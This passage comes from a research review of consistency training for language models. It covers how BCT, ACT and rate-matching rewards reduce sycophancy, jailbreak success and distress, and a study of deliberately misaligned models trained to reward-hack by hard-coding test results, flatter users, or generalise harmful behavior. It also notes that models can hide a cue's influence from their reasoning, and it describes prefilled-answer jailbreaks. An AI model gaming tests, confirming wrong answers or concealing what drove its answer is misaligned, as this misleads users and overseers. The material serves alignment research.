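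Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check for such influences would therefore lose a warning sign. Chua and colleagues were unlikely to notice this, because GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of the cases where it followed the suggestion.

Imran and colleagues propose matching only the rate of the unwanted behavior. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. Let $p_{\text{cue}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ be the shares of responses that choose the suggested answer, and let $T$ be 1 if a given response chooses it and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

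$$r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T - p_{\text{cue}}).$$

If the model chooses the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and any other response gets $0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.14$. Once the two rates are equal, the reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can still mention the cue.

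On the Llama model, rate matching reduced sycophantic answers to cues not used in training as much as BCT did, and the responses still mentioned those cues about as often as before. On GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching worked better than BCT. BCT's average gain disappeared on new cues there, mainly because it increased the effect of one of them, so the broad transfer that Chua and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 may not occur in other models. Rate matching isn't a complete solution, since GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the training cue less often after it. It also needed over 16,000 sampled responses for just 64 questions.

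Consistency training could also make models ignore correct suggestions, which most of these tests would miss because they suggest only wrong answers. Real users are often right. Suppose a model gets 50% of some difficult questions right by itself, while the specialists who use it suggest the correct answer 90% of the time. A model that ignores their suggestions stays at 50%, and one that always agrees reaches 90% but never catches an error. Ideally, the model would weigh each suggestion, but BCT can't teach this because its cues point to random options and so carry no information about the correct answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them to be selective.

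### Where the invariance applies

BCT acts on the output and ACT on the residual stream. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds losses at two other points. One matches the activity inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately. The other matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

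Matching attention reduced the effect of sycophancy cues on held-out tests to about 2% of its original size, averaged over five models, and matching feed-forward activity reduced it to 19%. BCT did substantially worse. Against jailbreaks, matching attention was about as effective as ACT.

The ranking reversed for failures that develop in the model's own response. Some attacks supply the opening words of the answer and let the model continue. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks, while the three internal methods had almost no training signal. In these models, a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so text placed after the prompt can't change the prompt's vectors. A loss that compares only those vectors is therefore close to zero before training starts.

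In another test, a simulated user rejected the model's answers up to 20 times in a row. Gemma 3 27B tends to respond to this with text that resembles emotional distress. BCT nearly removed this behavior, but all three internal methods made strong distress more common than before training. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the same mismatch, since the behavior develops over many responses and the losses compare only text that the two prompts share.

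They also checked whether training against one failure affects others. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is relative to the untrained model, and distress is scored from 0 to 10. The last column is the increase in harmful answers when an attacker supplies the opening words.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Distress | Supplied openings |
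|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Against sycophancy (feed-forward matching) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Against distress (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the data contained no sycophantic prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both failures involve confident but misleading context, so learning to resist it in one case helps in the other. But the evidence for this is mixed, because the same training didn't reduce jailbreaks on this test. Irpan and colleagues had reduced them from 76% to 11% on the same model with different data.

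Training against distress had the most harmful side effect, raising the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. The target responses in that training were calm and cooperative, and a model that has learned to stay cooperative under pressure will do badly when it should refuse. Each row comes from one method on one model, so other combinations might transfer differently.

### Models that misbehave from the start

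Most of these experiments used models that usually behave well when the prompt is clean. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens otherwise. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, which gave them 108 deliberately misaligned models:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by hard-coding the results that a test expects. These models learned from examples of such tricks.
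- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that results from training on a narrow kind of bad answer, in this case risky financial advice.
- The sycophantic models learned from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user was always right, and went on to confirm wrong answers too.
- The models with a spurious correlation learned from restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with good ratings, and then faced reviews where it didn't.

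Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods. In five, the misaligned model writes answers to new prompts and trains on the results. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three answers. Diverse decoding generates answers in three different ways and has a separate model choose one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. Self-refinement has the model revise a draft, and self-rewarding has it grade its answer and include the grade. The other two are BCT and ACT.

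The table shows the average change in misbehavior rate, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which the model trains on its single most likely answer, with no selection or revision.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
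| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control: own answers only | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani also counted how often misbehavior fell. It fell in 72% of runs for emergent misalignment, 63% for reward hacking, 50% for spurious correlations (the rate expected by chance), and only 25% for sycophancy.

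The largest effects in the table call for caution because, after BCT and ACT, the models scored only about 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. With the other methods they scored about 52%. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may hack less only because it is less capable. Irpan and colleagues saw no such loss with either method, so some part of this training setup was probably too aggressive.

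The effects also depended on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the five answer-writing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten. Africa and Mani used only one random seed at this size and call the results exploratory, but these results make it risky to assume that consistency training reduces reward hacking in larger models.

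### When selecting answers makes things worse

Africa and Mani derived a condition for methods that score several answers and keep the best one. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If the model draws $k$ independent answers to a prompt and $S_{(k)}$ is the highest score among them, then

$$P(\text{selected answer is misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big].$$

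Drawing more answers raises the highest score. Selection therefore makes misaligned answers more common if $\eta$ rises with the score, and rarer if $\eta$ falls. In the first case, the increase grows with $k$.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. Flattering answers sound confident, so 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. Among three answers, at least one has a high score with probability 7/8, so the selected answer is sycophantic with probability

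$$\tfrac78 \times 0.6 + \tfrac18 \times 0.4 = 57.5\%.$$

With the two rates swapped, it would be 42.5%. If both rates were 50%, selection would change nothing.

In most of the measurements, $\eta$ was nearly flat. In one case, 47 to 56% of answers were misaligned in every tenth of the score range. Selection there could have changed the misalignment rate by only a few percentage points, much less than the observed changes in reward hacking. Training on one unselected answer also reduced reward hacking about as much as, or more than, selecting from several did.

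This suggests that retraining on the model's own outputs is a main cause, and the control supports that. The control reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, at least as often as most of the consistency methods. But diverse decoding reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did, so retraining alone doesn't explain the whole effect.

Sycophancy was different, because the control barely changed its average rate while four of the five answer-writing methods increased it. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising answers contributes to the increase. But only one of the direct comparisons with the control was statistically significant, and the curves of $\eta$ were also flat for sycophancy, so the scores can't fully explain the increase. Selecting answers with an outside reward model, as many developers do, reduced sycophancy in only 2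 of 20 runs, although the average increase was small, at 1.5 points.

They suggest that the effect of consistency training depends on how stable a behavior is. In their experiments, sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Training a model to agree with itself would then weaken reward hacking and reinforce sycophancy. Such stable sycophancy is a spurious invariance, and a method that rewards only agreement cannot distinguish it from desirable behavior. The supporting evidence is indirect, because it compares two models instead of measuring how one model's answers vary from prompt to prompt. The answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

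### Why the results on sycophancy conflict

Two methods that reduced sycophancy for Chua and colleagues and for Irpan and colleagues increased it, on average, for Africa and Mani. One difference is the starting model. GPT-3.5, Gemma and Gemini usually give a sensible answer when nobody suggests one, whereas Africa and Mani's deliberately sycophantic models confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time before consistency training. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also seems to protect a model. The five answer-writing methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in models made from raw Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in models made from the instruction-tuned version.

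The target answers also differ. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option 5% of the time without a cue and 40% of the time with one. Perfect consistency with the clean prompt lowers the 40% to 5%. But if the target answers already confirm errors 78% of the time, perfect consistency leaves that rate at 78%. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to their models' answers to clean prompts, which they say often already contained the unwanted behavior. Irpan and colleagues had excluded such cases by training only on prompts where the clean behavior was safe, and they warned that a model could otherwise become consistently unsafe.

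This explains why sycophancy might stay the same, but not why it would rise. It also fits BCT and ACT less well than it fits the other methods. In Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no answer that the model could confirm. The damage seen in the MMLU scores may be a better explanation, since a model that can no longer do the arithmetic can't correct the user. The increase with BCT wasn't statistically significant, as sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs. With ACT, it fell in only 2 of 20.

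The tests also measured different things. Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on many subjects and counted how often the model chose the suggested option. Africa and Mani used one type of arithmetic problem and had another model judge whether the reply agreed with the user. Their result may partly reflect behavior specific to that type of problem.

The evidence that BCT reduces sycophancy in an ordinary assistant is fairly strong, because it comes from several models and separate research groups. There is also reasonable evidence that selecting and revising answers can entrench sycophancy, at least in models without instruction tuning. It is much less clear whether BCT itself entrenches sycophancy.

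A researcher could settle most of this conflict by applying BCT separately to two copies of the same sycophantic model, one trained on that model's own answers to clean prompts and the other on answers from the version before it became sycophantic. If only the second copy became less sycophantic, the source of the answers would explain the conflict. If both became more sycophantic and also failed the same arithmetic when the prompt didn't suggest an answer, damage from training would be the likelier cause.
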